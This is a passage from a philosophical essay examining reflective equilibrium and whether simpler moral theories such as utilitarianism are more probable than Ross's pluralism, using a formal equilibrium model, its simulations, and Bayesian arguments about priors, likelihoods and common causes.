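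The fourth row is the closest to Ross, since it keeps every judgment by making each one basic. It has the worst score in the table, even with the changed weights. It beats the theory with two principles only if faithfulness has more than fifteen times the weight of systematicity. (This is a little unfair to Ross, whose seven duties cover far more than seven cases.)

The last row shows a defect in the formula for systematicity. For a theory with one principle, *p* − 1 is zero and *S* is 1, however little the principle implies. "A father should pull his daughter out of a pond" therefore counts as a perfectly systematic moral theory, just like a principle that settles six of the seven questions. Beisbart and colleagues intended systematicity to increase with how much a theory implies, but their formula does this only for theories with at least two principles. Someone who abandons all her moral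 opinions except the one about the father loses only some faithfulness and still scores 0.9673.

Beisbart and colleagues don't let a person count several principles as one by joining them with "and", unless the combined sentence is already among those the model allows. They would similarly exclude sentences containing words like "grue". These rules keep the count of principles from being artificially low, but they depend on someone deciding in advance which sentences are eligible, and the model provides no way to assess that decision.

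### Simulations

Beisbart and colleagues proved that the process always stops. No step lowers the score, and there are only finitely many positions, so the person can't keep improving forever or cycle through the same positions. But the process may stop short of the best available position, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments.

To see how often this happens, they ran 500 simulations with random initial commitments and the standard weights. In 95% of them, the process ended at a position with the highest possible score. In 75% of those runs, the theory also implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else, which they call a full equilibrium. They then ran another 500 simulations with the initial commitments from their examples and random weights. Of these, 88% ended at a position with the highest possible score, and 65% of those were full equilibria.

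These figures describe how well the procedure finds high scores. They are not evidence that a high score indicates moral truth, because the sentences had no moral content and the simulations had no correct answers.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants over a much wider range of weights and starting points. They measured how often each variant reached a best position or a full equilibrium and whether its results were consistent. Because the results depended so heavily on the weights and the number of sentences, they drew no general conclusion about which variant performs best. They also counted "trivial" outcomes, in which a person ends up with one commitment and a one-sentence theory, and examined replacements for the systematicity formula because of its shortcomings.

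Other simulations test whether people who start with different views come to agree. Freivogel (2023) found that the model increases agreement but does not lead everyone to the same result. He concludes that several positions can be justified, but not every position. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model that guaranteed each person would reach an equilibrium individually. Even with many constraints on how people deliberated, they found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. The two findings are compatible, since people can come to agree on more questions while still holding many different overall positions.

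### Whether the method protects prejudice

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that a person's confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think the belief credible. If she starts with prejudices, making them coherent may only produce a coherent fiction. Singer made a related complaint in 2005 about most people's judgment that it is wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, but permissible to steer the trolley towards one person. He thinks this difference reflects an emotional response that evolved when people could kill each other only at close quarters. He sees no moral importance in how long a way of killing has been available, so he rejects a method that gives such judgments a central role.

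The complaint is largely right about narrow reflective equilibrium. The woman in the rescue example kept her lenient judgment about the holiday because she never asked where it came from. Filtering out hesitant judgments can make the problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right views who also feels a hesitant attraction to equality. Rawls's filter would remove the hesitant judgments before she could find principles that supported them.

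Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium reply that it can accommodate Singer's argument, and Folke Tersman suggests two ways. We could refuse to count emotionally distorted judgments as considered judgments, or we could count them and then overrule them, using Singer's evolutionary account as a background theory. Either way, someone who accepts the account can revise her view about the footbridge without abandoning the method.

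Singer thinks this reply makes the method "close to vacuous", because any good criticism of it becomes part of it. Scanlon, the contractualist, admits that the charge is largely correct. But he thinks the method still rules out treating any class of judgments or principles as justified before the process starts, or leaving any class of considered judgments out of it. Sidgwick gave the most authority to intuitions about very general principles, and on Scanlon's view he would have to argue for that preference. Someone who trusts only judgments about particular cases would also have to argue for doing so.

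Beisbart and colleagues point out that how conservative the formal model is depends on the weight it gives to faithfulness. With the standard weight of 0.10 it is not very conservative, since the person in the example can lose two of her five initial judgments, including the one about the surgeon. Even so, the method may leave a prejudice in place, because background theories can change a person's view only if she comes to believe them. A bigot could consider all the arguments and reach a wide equilibrium with his prejudice intact if he dismisses every unflattering explanation of his attitudes as propaganda.

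### Whether it permits monstrous conclusions

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made the opposite objection in 2010. Someone who is calm, informed, confident and disinterested could judge that killing people at random is morally required. Rawls's filters concern the conditions under which a person makes a judgment, so they would not exclude this one. If the rest of the person's views fit around it, the equilibrium will include it. Kelly and McGrath propose admitting only judgments that are justified to begin with.

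Knight, who has defended reflective equilibrium, doubts that such a restriction is as commonsensical as it seems. The usual objection is that we would need to know which moral judgments are justified before starting the inquiry meant to tell us. A restriction strict enough to exclude every unjustified judgment would already include a good deal of moral theory. That seems right for disputed cases like the transplant, but it is less persuasive for random killing, because most people would exclude the judgment that it is acceptable without needing a theory.

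Scanlon replies that reaching equilibrium does not automatically justify anyone's principles. If another person carries out the process conscientiously and reaches terrible conclusions, we can retrace the steps to see where she and we diverged. She may have started with different judgments, never considered a certain principle, or revised a judgment she should have kept. If we think her decisions were worse than ours, we can deny that her conclusions are justified. If we can find no fault with either set of decisions, Scanlon thinks the two views may be equally justified, which he regards as pluralism rather than relativism.

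This keeps the method from supporting random killing, but if two people can both be in equilibrium and only one is justified, something other than equilibrium must make the difference. We use our own judgments to decide which of her steps were bad, and she could do the same to us. Defenders compare her to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, who can follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions. The comparison is fair, but a biologist can point to fossils, whereas Ross thought that in ethics we have nothing to consult except further reflection.

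The complaints about prejudice and permissiveness can both be correct. A method that keeps people close to their initial judgments protects their prejudices and leads people who start with different judgments to different conclusions. Weakening the tie to initial judgments does not obviously help. If the formal model gives no weight to faithfulness to those judgments, every theory with one principle gets a perfect score, as long as the person believes exactly what it implies. The principle "kill people at random" would score as well as "save the most lives". The process would still start from a person's actual judgments and would usually keep her away from the random-killing theory, but that theory's score would be no lower.

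### Where the weight for simplicity comes from

Beisbart and colleagues gave systematicity more than half the total weight but do not claim to have shown that it deserves so much. They report that a range of nearby weights gives the same results in their examples, and they discuss how to choose the weights. One could look for weights that produce the results defenders of the method expect, let the weights vary with the topic, or leave the choice to each person.

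Choosing weights that produce the expected results can't justify a preference for simple theories. If a philosopher gives systematicity a low weight because a higher one would force her to give up the transplant verdict, she has already decided that the verdict matters more than simplicity. A systematizer could choose a high weight because he is happy to give it up. The problem is plainer if each person sets their own weights, since the two could then apply the method perfectly, agree about every step and never settle their disagreement about the surgeon.

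The informal method also doesn't require a person to prefer fewer principles. Rawls wanted principles that explain and extend our judgments. Explaining many judgments at once usually favours general principles, but he didn't say how much simplicity would justify giving up a judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a version without principles, in which a person only has to make her judgments consistent at every level of generality. Under that version, a utilitarian with one very general judgment and an opponent of moral theory with thousands of specific ones could both be in equilibrium.

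Someone seeking reflective equilibrium may find it plausible, on reflection, that a theory with fewer basic duties is more likely to be right. Under Scanlon's terms, this belief has to compete with her judgment about the surgeon, and she can't give it extra authority in advance. She could strengthen it with a background theory, provided the theory meets Daniels's requirement of independent support. She would need a reason from outside the dispute to think that simpler theories are more probable, and the fact that simple moral theories give the verdicts she likes would not be enough.

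## Whether simpler moral theories are more probable to begin with

A simple moral theory could be more probable than a complicated one because it explains the evidence better, or because it was more probable before anyone considered the evidence. Bayes' theorem separates these two advantages. If *S* is a simple theory, *C* a complicated one and *E* the evidence, then

P(*S*|*E*)/P(*C*|*E*) = P(*S*)/P(*C*) × P(*E*|*S*)/P(*E*|*C*).

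The ratio P(*S*)/P(*C*) compares the theories' prior probabilities. The last ratio compares their likelihoods, meaning how strongly each theory would lead us to expect the evidence. In ethics, most of the evidence would consist of considered judgments. Suppose people's judgments about promises, surgeons and so on are 20 times as likely if Ross is right as if utilitarianism is right. Someone who thought the two theories equally probable beforehand should now favour Ross by 20 to 1, but someone who thought utilitarianism 64 times as probable beforehand should still favour it by 3.2 to 1. Simple theories would therefore need a much higher prior probability than complex ones to justify rejecting more than a few firm judgments.

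Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, argues that the main reasons for preferring simple theories in science do not extend to philosophy. He also calls for revising common morality, but he bases that call on evidence of bias, so the two positions are consistent. Bradley (2017), in *Philosophers should prefer simpler theories*, replies that the good reasons for preferring simple theories in science can apply in philosophy too. Both mainly discuss whether the mind is physical and whether properties exist in addition to the objects that have them. These are questions in metaphysics, so it takes some work to see which of their points hold for ethics.

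### The success of science

Scientists prefer simple theories, and science has gone very well. Huemer sets out an argument from this track record, roughly as follows:

1. Science has been very successful at finding truths.
2. The best explanation is that scientific methods tend to lead to the truth.
3. A preference for simple theories is central to those methods.
4. So simplicity is probably a sign of truth.

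The argument that simpler scientific theories are more likely to be true extends to moral theories only if whatever is a sign of truth in science is also a sign of truth in ethics.

Bradley thinks the argument is circular even within science. A demon could have made a false science look successful, and the natural reason for dismissing this idea is that it is needlessly complicated. Someone who already trusts simplicity in science can ignore that worry, but it is less clear that simplicity is responsible for science's success. Scientists seldom choose between theories that differ only in simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a favourite example, Einstein's special theory of relativity, which eliminated the ether, the medium through which physicists had thought light travelled. The rival theory needed the ether, but it also contained several ad hoc repairs and made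 motion through the ether undetectable, so physicists had other reasons to drop it.

The encyclopedia's better test is a dispute about why regions separated by natural barriers have different species. Darwin and Wallace explained this by migration and natural selection. Their opponents posited land bridges that had since disappeared or, in the 1950s, shifting continents, and critics complained that these extra entities were unnecessary. Continents do move, so a preference for fewer entities counted against something real. Complicated models have also had some striking successes lately. Dubova and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, mention protein folding and climate forecasting. (A model can predict well without stating the basic laws, so these successes don't show that the laws are complicated.)

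Even if simpler theories had always turned out to be right in physics, we would not learn much about ethics. Huemer points out that the track-record argument doesn't explain why simple theories tend to be true, so we can't tell whether the reason holds outside science. He adds that it might matter that philosophers rely more on thought experiments and usually present their claims as necessary truths, whereas most scientific hypotheses could have been false. Both differences apply to ethics. The transplant case is a thought experiment, and utilitarians normally think their theory would be true however the world had turned out.

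The sciences also differ in how far they favor simplicity. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, cites Wesley Salmon's observation that in anthropology and sociology, a very simple hypothesis may be implausible because it is probably an oversimplification. Promises, gratitude and punishment are closer to the subject matter of anthropology than to that of physics, so physics looks like an arbitrary choice of model for moral theory, though the truth about them may still be simple. McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, adds that the scientific case for parsimony is strongest where data are noisy, because complicated models tend to fit the noise. He argues that unreliable intuitions are usually systematically biased, and that a preference for simple theories does not correct this bias.

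The record of simple theories within ethics gives no clear support to the view that they are more probable. Huemer notes that philosophy has nothing like the consensus, technology or successful predictions of the natural sciences. The nearest moral equivalent of a successful prediction might be a theory that implied a practice was wrong before most people thought so. In a society that accepted slavery, someone who thought that everyone's happiness counts equally had a reason to condemn it that their neighbours lacked. But so did a Kantian, and so did anyone who believed in Ross's duty not to harm people and applied it to everyone. We would also have to count very simple principles with dreadful records, such as "Always advance the interests of your own nation".

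Assessing a theory's record also requires deciding which verdicts are correct. A utilitarian could regard the verdict that the surgeon was right to kill as a discovery that most people have yet to accept, while Ross would regard it as a mistake. We can therefore assess the theories' records only by relying on some of the judgments in dispute.

### No upper limit to complexity

The boundary asymmetry argument, which Huemer traces to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, avoids history altogether. Applied to ethics, it runs as follows:

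1. The correct moral theory has some degree of complexity, which we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. There is a lowest degree but no highest, since one can always add another basic duty.
3. The probabilities of all the degrees sum to 1.
4. Infinitely many probabilities can sum to 1 only if they eventually approach 0.
5. So very high degrees of complexity are less probable than at least some lower ones.

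This seems sound, but "eventually" could be a long way off. Suppose we measure complexity by the number of basic principles, so that utilitarianism has degree 1 and Ross's theory has degree 7. Suppose also, for now, that each degree contains only one theory. The table compares three ways of assigning prior probabilities. The last column also takes into account the evidence from the earlier example, which favoured Ross's theory by 20 to 1.

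| Prior probability of degree *i* | Degree 1 | Degree 7 | Odds before the evidence | Odds after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2<sup>*i*</sup> | 0.5 | 0.0078 | 64 to 1 for utilitarianism | 3.2 to 1 for utilitarianism |
| 0.01 × 0.99<sup>*i*−1</sup> | 0.01 | 0.0094 | 1.06 to 1 for utilitarianism | 18.8 to 1 for Ross |
| 0.0009 for each of the first 1,000 degrees, then falling | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | Even | 20 to 1 for Ross |

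All three assignments can sum to 1, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another, so we can't use it to decide how much weight to give simplicity. It even allows probabilities that rise to a peak at degree 7 and then fall. Huemer finds it more natural for them to fall throughout, since otherwise we would wonder what was special about the peak. That is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the subject. But the probabilities in the first two rows of the table both fall throughout, and they lead to opposite conclusions about Ross.

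The result also depends on how we count. If we use the shorter version of Ross's list, with five duties, the odds in the first row drop from 64:1 to 16:1. If we count basic values as well as principles, utilitarianism scores 2 and Ross's theory scores 11, and the odds rise to 512:1.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffreys gave a scientific law the prior probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, with *k* calculated from the law's differential equation. Moral theories don't have differential equations, and Karl Popper found a problem with the proposal even in science. Jeffreys gave the family of straight lines, *y* = *a* + *bx*, a higher probability than the family of parabolas, *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*². But the second family includes every straight line, as the case where *c* = 0, so the first family can't be more probable.

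Utilitarianism is roughly the special case of Ross's pluralism in which every duty except producing good has a weight of zero. If pluralism allows zero weights, utilitarianism can't be the more probable of the two. The usual solution is to require the weights of the other duties to differ from zero. The two theories then exclude each other, and the axioms of probability don't determine which is more probable.

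A theory with no basic duties, on which nothing is right or wrong, is even simpler than utilitarianism. If we favour one duty over seven simply because one is fewer, we should also favour none over one. Philosophers do use simplicity in this way. Bradley mentions Gilbert Harman, who denied that there are objective moral facts on the ground that we don't need them to explain our moral judgments. A systematizer can answer that the empty theory is ruled out because cruelty is obviously wrong. But that answer lets a firm judgment outweigh a gain in simplicity, and Ross asks for the same allowance for each of his six additional duties.

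Huemer excludes philosophy from the boundary argument for a different reason. The argument suits cases like the discovery of Neptune, because an astronomer who posits one new planet could have posited any number of them. He thinks the dispute about the mind is about how the mental and the physical are related, and that this question has only a few possible answers. Bradley replies that the answers still differ in how many kinds of substance they posit, and that there is no obvious limit to how many kinds there could be.

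Bradley's reply works better in ethics than in metaphysics. Monists and pluralists about principles openly disagree about how many basic duties there are, and an eighth duty would be another item of the same kind, as a second new planet would be. Huemer could say that the real question is what makes acts right, but rival answers to that question also imply different numbers of basic duties. So the boundary argument probably applies to moral theories, although its conclusion is too weak to help a systematizer much.

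### How many complicated theories there are

Each degree of complexity may contain many theories, and the numerousness argument relies on this:

1. Sort the possible theories by their degree of complexity.
2. Give each degree the same prior probability, or roughly the same.
3. Divide that probability equally among the theories of that degree.
4. Higher degrees contain more theories.
5. So, on average, each complicated theory is less probable than each simple one.

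Suppose there are 20 candidates for a basic duty, and consider only theories with one duty and theories with seven. There are 20 one-duty theories and 77,520 seven-duty theories, the number of ways to choose seven duties from 20. If we give each group a probability of one half, each one-duty theory gets 1/40 and each seven-duty theory gets 1/155,040. Any particular simple theory is then 3,876 times as probable as any particular complicated one.

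Huemer points out that even this large advantage is compatible with the truth's probably being complicated. Suppose we are 90% confident that there are seven basic duties. Each theory with one duty then has a probability of 0.5%, and each theory with seven has about 0.0012%, so a given one-duty theory is still 431 times as probable as a given seven-duty theory. Someone with these probabilities should think that utilitarianism is almost certainly false but still much more likely to be true than Ross's exact list.

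The transplant case depends less on whether Ross's whole list is correct than on whether it matters in its own right that the surgeon would be harming someone. Not harming people is one of the seven duties in 35% of the theories that have seven. Including the theory on which it is the only duty, the probability that it is a basic duty is 32%. Many pluralist theories can imply that the surgeon must not kill his patient, and their probabilities add up.

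Huemer doubts that the more complicated theories are more numerous in metaphysics. There are at least three theories on which only one kind of thing is basic (the physical, the mental, or something neutral between them), but only one on which the mental and the physical are both basic. Similarly, of the four moral theories compared earlier, only Ross's has more than one principle. If the simpler and more complicated groups each get half the probability, Ross's theory gets one half and the other three get one sixth each.

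Bradley objects that a prior has to cover every theory that might have been true, whether or not anyone now defends it. With four possible kinds of substance, there are four theories with one kind and six with two. If each group gets half the probability, each one-kind theory gets 1/8 and each two-kind theory gets 1/12. The objection also applies to ethics, where it is easy to invent duties and combine them into lists that nobody has defended. On a related question, Bradley suggests that the argument favours the view that all reasons for action depend on desires over the view that only some do.

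Counting theories is harder than my list of 20 candidates makes it look. For any thing or mixture of things, there is a theory on which people should maximize it. If infinitely many theories have one principle, they can't share a positive probability equally. We could instead sort theories by the length of their statements, since there are only finitely many sentences of a given length, but then the result would depend on the language we state them in, as it does with Kolmogorov complexity.

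It is also unclear what counts as a single theory. Ross left the weighing of duties to judgment, so his list covers many theories with different weights, and its probability is the sum of theirs. Bradley accepts that the numerousness and boundary arguments apply only when one theory is strictly more complex than the other, so they can't rank utilitarianism against Kant's theory.

### Simplicity as a starting assumption

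Someone could give simple theories a higher prior without any of these arguments. Brenner (2023) does this in *Theoretical virtues and the methodological analogy between science and metaphysics*. He admits that there may be no successful argument for giving them a higher prior, but thinks we may be justified in doing so anyway, and may have to do so to answer wide-ranging scepticism.

Brenner mainly aims to answer critics who say that the history of science discredits simplicity. Newton's physics was simple and turned out to be false. Brenner replies that simplicity raises a theory's probability without guaranteeing its truth, and that new evidence can make a theory improbable even if it was probable to begin with. Scientists could have rescued Newton's physics by supposing that gremlins had tampered with the instruments Arthur Eddington used to measure how starlight bends around the sun.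 That hypothesis fits the observations perfectly, but Brenner thinks nobody considered it because it was so needlessly complicated.

The gremlins have counterparts in ethics. "Keep your promises, except those you make on the first Tuesday of March 2090" agrees with every judgment that anyone has made about an actual promise. We reject it immediately, perhaps because it is needlessly complicated, or perhaps because the date obviously doesn't matter. Brenner allows that his argument would survive if the gremlins had some defect besides complexity. In any case, Ross would reject the Tuesday exception as quickly as a utilitarian would. A preference for simplicity might rule out pointless exceptions without being strong enough to rule out a duty of gratitude.

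The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that it can be hard to tell an a priori defence of simplicity from no defence. In ethics, a preference for simpler theories would itself be an intuition. Ross didn't share it, and those who do would still have to weigh it against their judgments about particular cases.

Brenner also thinks that the comparison with science gives metaphysicians no reason to treat agreement with common sense as a virtue. That point does not carry over easily to ethics. If considered judgments are the evidence, then a moral theory that agrees with them is more like a scientific theory that agrees with observations than one that agrees with popular opinion.

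Lange defends simplicity differently. He objects that Huemer considered only theories about what exists, whereas some philosophers try to state the norms behind an existing practice explicitly. Lange argues that two of the reasons for valuing simplicity in science also apply to this work, though more strongly in some disputes than in others. Moral philosophy can be work of this kind. But Lange denies that simplicity always counts in a theory's favour, and Rudolf Carnap, whose criteria philosophers often use for such projects, ranked simplicity below fidelity to past practice. Lange's defence seems better suited to refining common morality than to overturning it.

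Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, argues against the general principle that the simpler of two otherwise equal theories is more probable. If "otherwise equal" means that the theories have the same prior probability and the same likelihood, Bayes' theorem makes them equally probable given the evidence, even if one is simpler. If it means something else, the principle has counterexamples.

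Roche's counterexample concerns two winged species that share a parent species, which itself descends from a wingless ancestor. Wings may have evolved once, in the parent species, or separately in each of the two. The simpler hypothesis is that a change occurred on exactly one of the three branches in this family tree, and the other is that changes occurred on exactly two. If a change on each branch has a probability of 0.5, both hypotheses have a prior of 0.375, and they remain equally probable after the evidence. If the probability of a change is 0.1, the priors are 0.243 and 0.027, and the simpler hypothesis is favoured by 9 to 1. Roche also gives it a higher likelihood in this version, but both likelihoods are one third, so this counts the same advantage twice. The simpler hypothesis is more probable only when background information makes changes rare.

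Roche says that the general principle fails in every subject, which would include ethics. Brenner could answer that he means probabilities before any background information, whereas the example includes some. But moral philosophers always have some background information, and they usually know a good deal about promises and gratitude before they compare theories. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, describes the razor as covering various possible principles, and he has long argued that each appeal to parsimony depends on assumptions about its subject.

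The same calculation works for duties. Suppose that each of Ross's seven duties has an independent probability *p* of being basic. The probability that only the duty to help others is basic is *p*(1 − *p*)⁶, and the probability that all seven duties are basic is *p*⁷. If *p* is 0.5, these are equal. If *p* is 0.1, the theory with one duty is 531,441 times as probable as the theory with seven, and if *p* is 0.9, the theory with seven is more probable by the same factor. Ross in effect arrived at a high value of *p* by reflecting on promises, past wrongs and the rest, one at a time. A utilitarian who prefers a low value needs some reason, other than the number of duties, to doubt that these things matter in themselves.

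## Whether the evidence favours one moral principle over many

The evidence might favour simple moral theories even if there is no reason to give them a higher prior probability. If two theories are equally probable beforehand, Bayes' theorem implies that the evidence favours the one with the higher likelihood, meaning the one that makes the evidence more probable, by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

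A simple theory usually allows fewer outcomes than a complicated one. Since the probabilities of all the outcomes must sum to 1, it gives the outcomes it does allow a higher probability on average. Huemer imagines a simple theory that allows two equally likely outcomes, and a complicated theory that allows the same two and two more. The first outcome has a probability of 1/2 on the simple theory and 1/4 on the complicated one, so observing it supports the simple theory twice as strongly. Either of the extra outcomes would have refuted the simple theory but not the complicated one.

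### Lines, parabolas and power cuts

Huemer thinks this is the most promising account of why simplicity matters in science. He illustrates it with two hypotheses, one that the graph of *y* against *x* is a straight line and the other that it is a parabola. Neither hypothesis specifies the constants in its equation, so we can adjust them to fit the data. Some parabola passes as close as we like to any three points with different values of *x*, so three measurements could never count decisively against the parabola hypothesis.

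Suppose the first two points are (1, 2) and (2, 4). If the relationship is a straight line, *y* must be 6 when *x* is 3. If it is a parabola, *y* could be anything, but say every whole number from 1 to 20 is equally likely. Measuring *y* and getting 6 would then favour the line by 20 to 1.

Positing extra things can have the same effect as adding constants to an equation. When Urbain Le Verrier posited Neptune to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, he could adjust the new planet's mass and orbit. With 83 new planets, he could have made 166 such adjustments and explained a far wider range of irregularities.

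Another of Huemer's examples shows that the simpler hypothesis does not always benefit. You are at home with only a lamp and a computer running, and both go off at the same moment. Either there was a power cut, or the bulb burned out and the computer crashed. A power cut would have stopped both at once, whereas two separate faults could have happened hours apart, so the evidence strongly favours the power cut.

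Now suppose you leave both devices running, spend six months in Hawaii and find them off when you return. Power cuts are usually short, so a power cut would have to have started shortly before you arrived, but two separate faults could have happened at any time in the six months. The evidence now favours two faults. A power cut is still the simpler hypothesis, but Huemer sees no reason to give it even a little extra credit for that. The verdict changes because in the first case you knew exactly when each device stopped, while here you know only that both stopped at some point. By the same reasoning, moral evidence favours a single principle only if it is precise enough that several independent principles would have been unlikely to produce it.

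### Matching essays

The power cut is a common cause of two events. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that an improbable coincidence probably has a common cause. One of his examples is a pair of neighbouring geysers that spout irregularly but always together. The slides *Ockham's Razors*, on Elliott Sober's 2015 book of that name, give figures for this example. If each geyser spouts for one hour a week and they are independent, they should spout together for about one hour every 168 weeks. If they spout together every week, they probably have a common source.

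In Sober's standard example, which he takes from Wesley Salmon, two students hand in identical essays. They may have agreed to copy a file they found on the internet, or they may have worked separately. The essays could match either way, but a match is vastly more probable if the students copied. Copying is also the simpler hypothesis, since it gives the two essays one origin.

The strength of the evidence depends on what the essays have in common. Both being divided into paragraphs is hardly evidence of copying, but both misspelling the same word in the same way is strong evidence. Sober connects this to Darwin's view that useful similarities between two species are weak evidence that they share an ancestor. Natural selection could have produced the same useful trait twice, but it is less likely to have produced the same useless trait twice.

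Background assumptions matter too. Suppose Susan visits a lake every day for a week and sees a single red sailboat each time, and that one in ten of the lake's boats is red. The probability of seeing red every day is 1/10 if it was the same boat each time and 1/10,000,000 if there were seven different boats. To compare the hypotheses this way, we need to know roughly how common red boats are and, as Sober points out, that boats don't change colour from day to day.

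### Zhao's argument for a single principle

Zhao applies this reasoning to morality. It is wrong to injure people, to break promises and to fail to return kindness. A pluralist explains these facts with separate duties, which Zhao compares to explaining the matching essays with separate causes. Someone who believes in a single principle says that all these acts are wrong because they share a feature, such as causing suffering. Zhao first assumes that both explanations fit the facts equally well.

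If there are many independent duties, the facts could have been very different. Injuring people might have been wrong while breaking promises was permissible, or the other way round. With *n* kinds of act, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible patterns of wrong and permissible acts, and only one of them is the actual pattern. If a single feature makes acts wrong, then the choice of feature settles the whole pattern, so *m* candidate features allow at most *m* patterns. The actual facts are therefore much more probable if there is a single principle. (Zhao thinks that only moral realists can use this argument, since it concerns which theory is more likely to match the moral facts.)

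Zhao gives no figures, but an invented example shows how the argument works. Suppose there are 10 kinds of act and 20 candidate features. Suppose also that all the patterns are equally likely under pluralism, and all the features are equally likely under the single-principle view. The likelihood is then 1/1,024 under pluralism and 1/20 under the single-principle view, which favours a single principle by about 51 to 1.

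In practice we have only fallible judgments about the moral facts, as Zhao recognizes. Suppose that each judgment has an independent probability of 0.1 of being mistaken. If the best single feature agrees with all but *k* of the ten judgments, the likelihood of a single principle is

(1/20) × 0.9<sup>10−*k*</sup> × 0.1<sup>*k*</sup>.

The likelihood of pluralism is still 1/1,024. Under pluralism, each act is as likely to be wrong as not, so the probability of judging it wrong is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

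| Judgments | Likelihood of a single principle | Likelihood of pluralism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infallible, and the principle fits all ten | 0.0500 | 0.00098 | 51 to 1 for a single principle |
| Fallible, and it fits all ten | 0.0174 | 0.00098 | 18 to 1 for a single principle |
| Fallible, and it misses one | 0.0019 | 0.00098 | 2 to 1 for a single principle |
| Fallible, and it misses two | 0.0002 | 0.00098 | 4.5 to 1 for pluralism |

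Each miss replaces a factor of 0.9 with 0.1, so it divides the single principle's advantage by nine. The formula leaves out the other 19 features. If they agree with the judgments about half the time, as they would by chance, including them raises the single principle's likelihood by less than 3%.

Zhao says that people who have less confidence in their judgments have more reason to accept a simple theory that conflicts with some of them. In this example, that is true only up to a point. If the principle conflicts with two judgments out of ten, the evidence favours pluralism by 2.9 to 1 even at the error rate most favourable to the principle, 0.2. Higher error rates make all the judgments weaker evidence, including the eight that support the principle. General distrust of moral judgments therefore can't make the evidence favour the simple theory here, but a specific reason to think that the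 two judgments that conflict with it are the mistaken ones could.

### How flexible pluralism is

The result in this example depends heavily on the number of judgments. With 100 judgments and the same error rate, the single principle could fail to match 25 of them and still lead by 2.3 to 1. This is because the argument treats pluralism as a separate coin toss for every kind of act, which no pluralist believes. Ross applies seven basic duties to any number of cases. If having promised is a reason to visit a friend, it is also a reason to repay a loan.

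A fairer comparison would use the 20 one-duty theories and 77,520 seven-duty theories from the numerousness argument. If the best theory of each kind fits the judgments equally well, the evidence favours the single principle by 3,876 to 1. Each additional judgment that only the pluralist theory fits divides this ratio by nine, however many judgments there are in total. After three such judgments the evidence favours the single principle by only 5.3 to 1, and after four it favours the pluralist theory by 1.7 to 1.

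This is a little generous to Ross, because his duties also need weights. If we let the pluralist put the seven duties in any order of priority, there are 5,040 times as many possible theories. (Ross didn't think the duties had a fixed order, so this is only a rough substitute for his weights.) The single principle can then conflict with seven more judgments than the pluralist theory does and still be favoured, but not with eight. A theory that conflicts with common verdicts about surgeons, promises to the dead and gratitude could easily reach eight, if these count as separate pieces of evidence.

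The figure of 3,876 represents the same advantage here as in the numerousness argument, where it described the prior probabilities of individual theories. Huemer distinguishes a model, which leaves some details open, from a specific theory, which fills them in. The claim that there are seven basic duties of some kind is like a model, and it makes our judgments fairly improbable because it allows so many others. Ross's exact list makes our judgments much more probable, but it is only one of 77,520 possible lists, so it starts with a lower prior.

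Lange makes a similar point about the students. The hypothesis that they worked separately and happened to write exactly the same words gives the match a probability of 1, just as the copying hypothesis does, so by one standard measure the match confirms both equally. The coincidence hypothesis is bad because it was wildly improbable to begin with. So anyone who has already given Ross's list a low prior because there are so many possible lists can't count the same fact against it again when comparing likelihoods.

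The number of candidate features is also open to dispute. Zhao holds that the number of possibilities each hypothesis allows determines how far simplicity favours truth, but we have to decide what counts as a possibility. If any set of kinds of act can define a feature, ten kinds have 1,024 possible features, and the single principle loses its entire advantage. We would naturally exclude features like "being either an injury or a broken promise", but that requires the same restriction on vocabulary that we needed to measure simplicity. Zhao also assumes that a feature always has the same moral relevance. Particularists think that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, so they see moral features as more like the chameleon sailboats.

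Equal probabilities also need a defence. Susan could find out how common each colour of sailboat is, but nobody can survey a collection of moralities to see how often promise-breaking is wrong. Sober raises a similar problem about a case in physics. William Jefferys and James Berger compared Einstein's general relativity with a version of Newton's theory that has an extra adjustable constant. They calculated that the drift in Mercury's orbit was at least 27 times as likely on Einstein's theory. They assumed that the constant was as likely to be positive as negative, because they saw no reason to favour either. *Ockham's Razors* quotes Sober's objection that "having no reason to assume asymmetry is not a reason to assume symmetry".

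The objection applies to the ten kinds of act. If a pluralist thought that each had a 75% chance of being wrong, the probability of all ten being wrong would be 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or 0.056, which is slightly higher than the single principle's 0.05. He would need a reason for choosing 75% other than the judgments he was about to use as evidence, but someone who chose 50% would need a reason too.

### Whether the judgments are independent

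The calculations have treated mistakes as independent, but moral judgments often share a source. Suppose the single principle conflicts with two of ten judgments, both about promises to people who have died. If one feeling of loyalty produces both judgments, they are probably either both right or both wrong. If that feeling is misleading with probability 0.1, the two conflicts count as one mistake, and the likelihood of the single principle is (1/20) × 0.9⁸ × 0.1, or 0.0022. The evidence then favours the single principle by 2.2 to 1, instead of favouring pluralism by 4.5 to 1. Someone who collects twenty variations on the transplant case may therefore have far fewer than twenty independent pieces of evidence against utilitarianism.

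Shared sources can also weaken the case for a single principle. Matching essays are evidence of how the students produced them. Similarly, a pattern in our moral judgments is first of all evidence of how we make those judgments. If we condemn injury, betrayal and ingratitude because we sympathize with the victims, then sympathy is the common cause of those judgments. If sympathy would have led us to the same judgments whether there is one basic duty or many, then the judgments are equally likely on both hypotheses and don't favour either.

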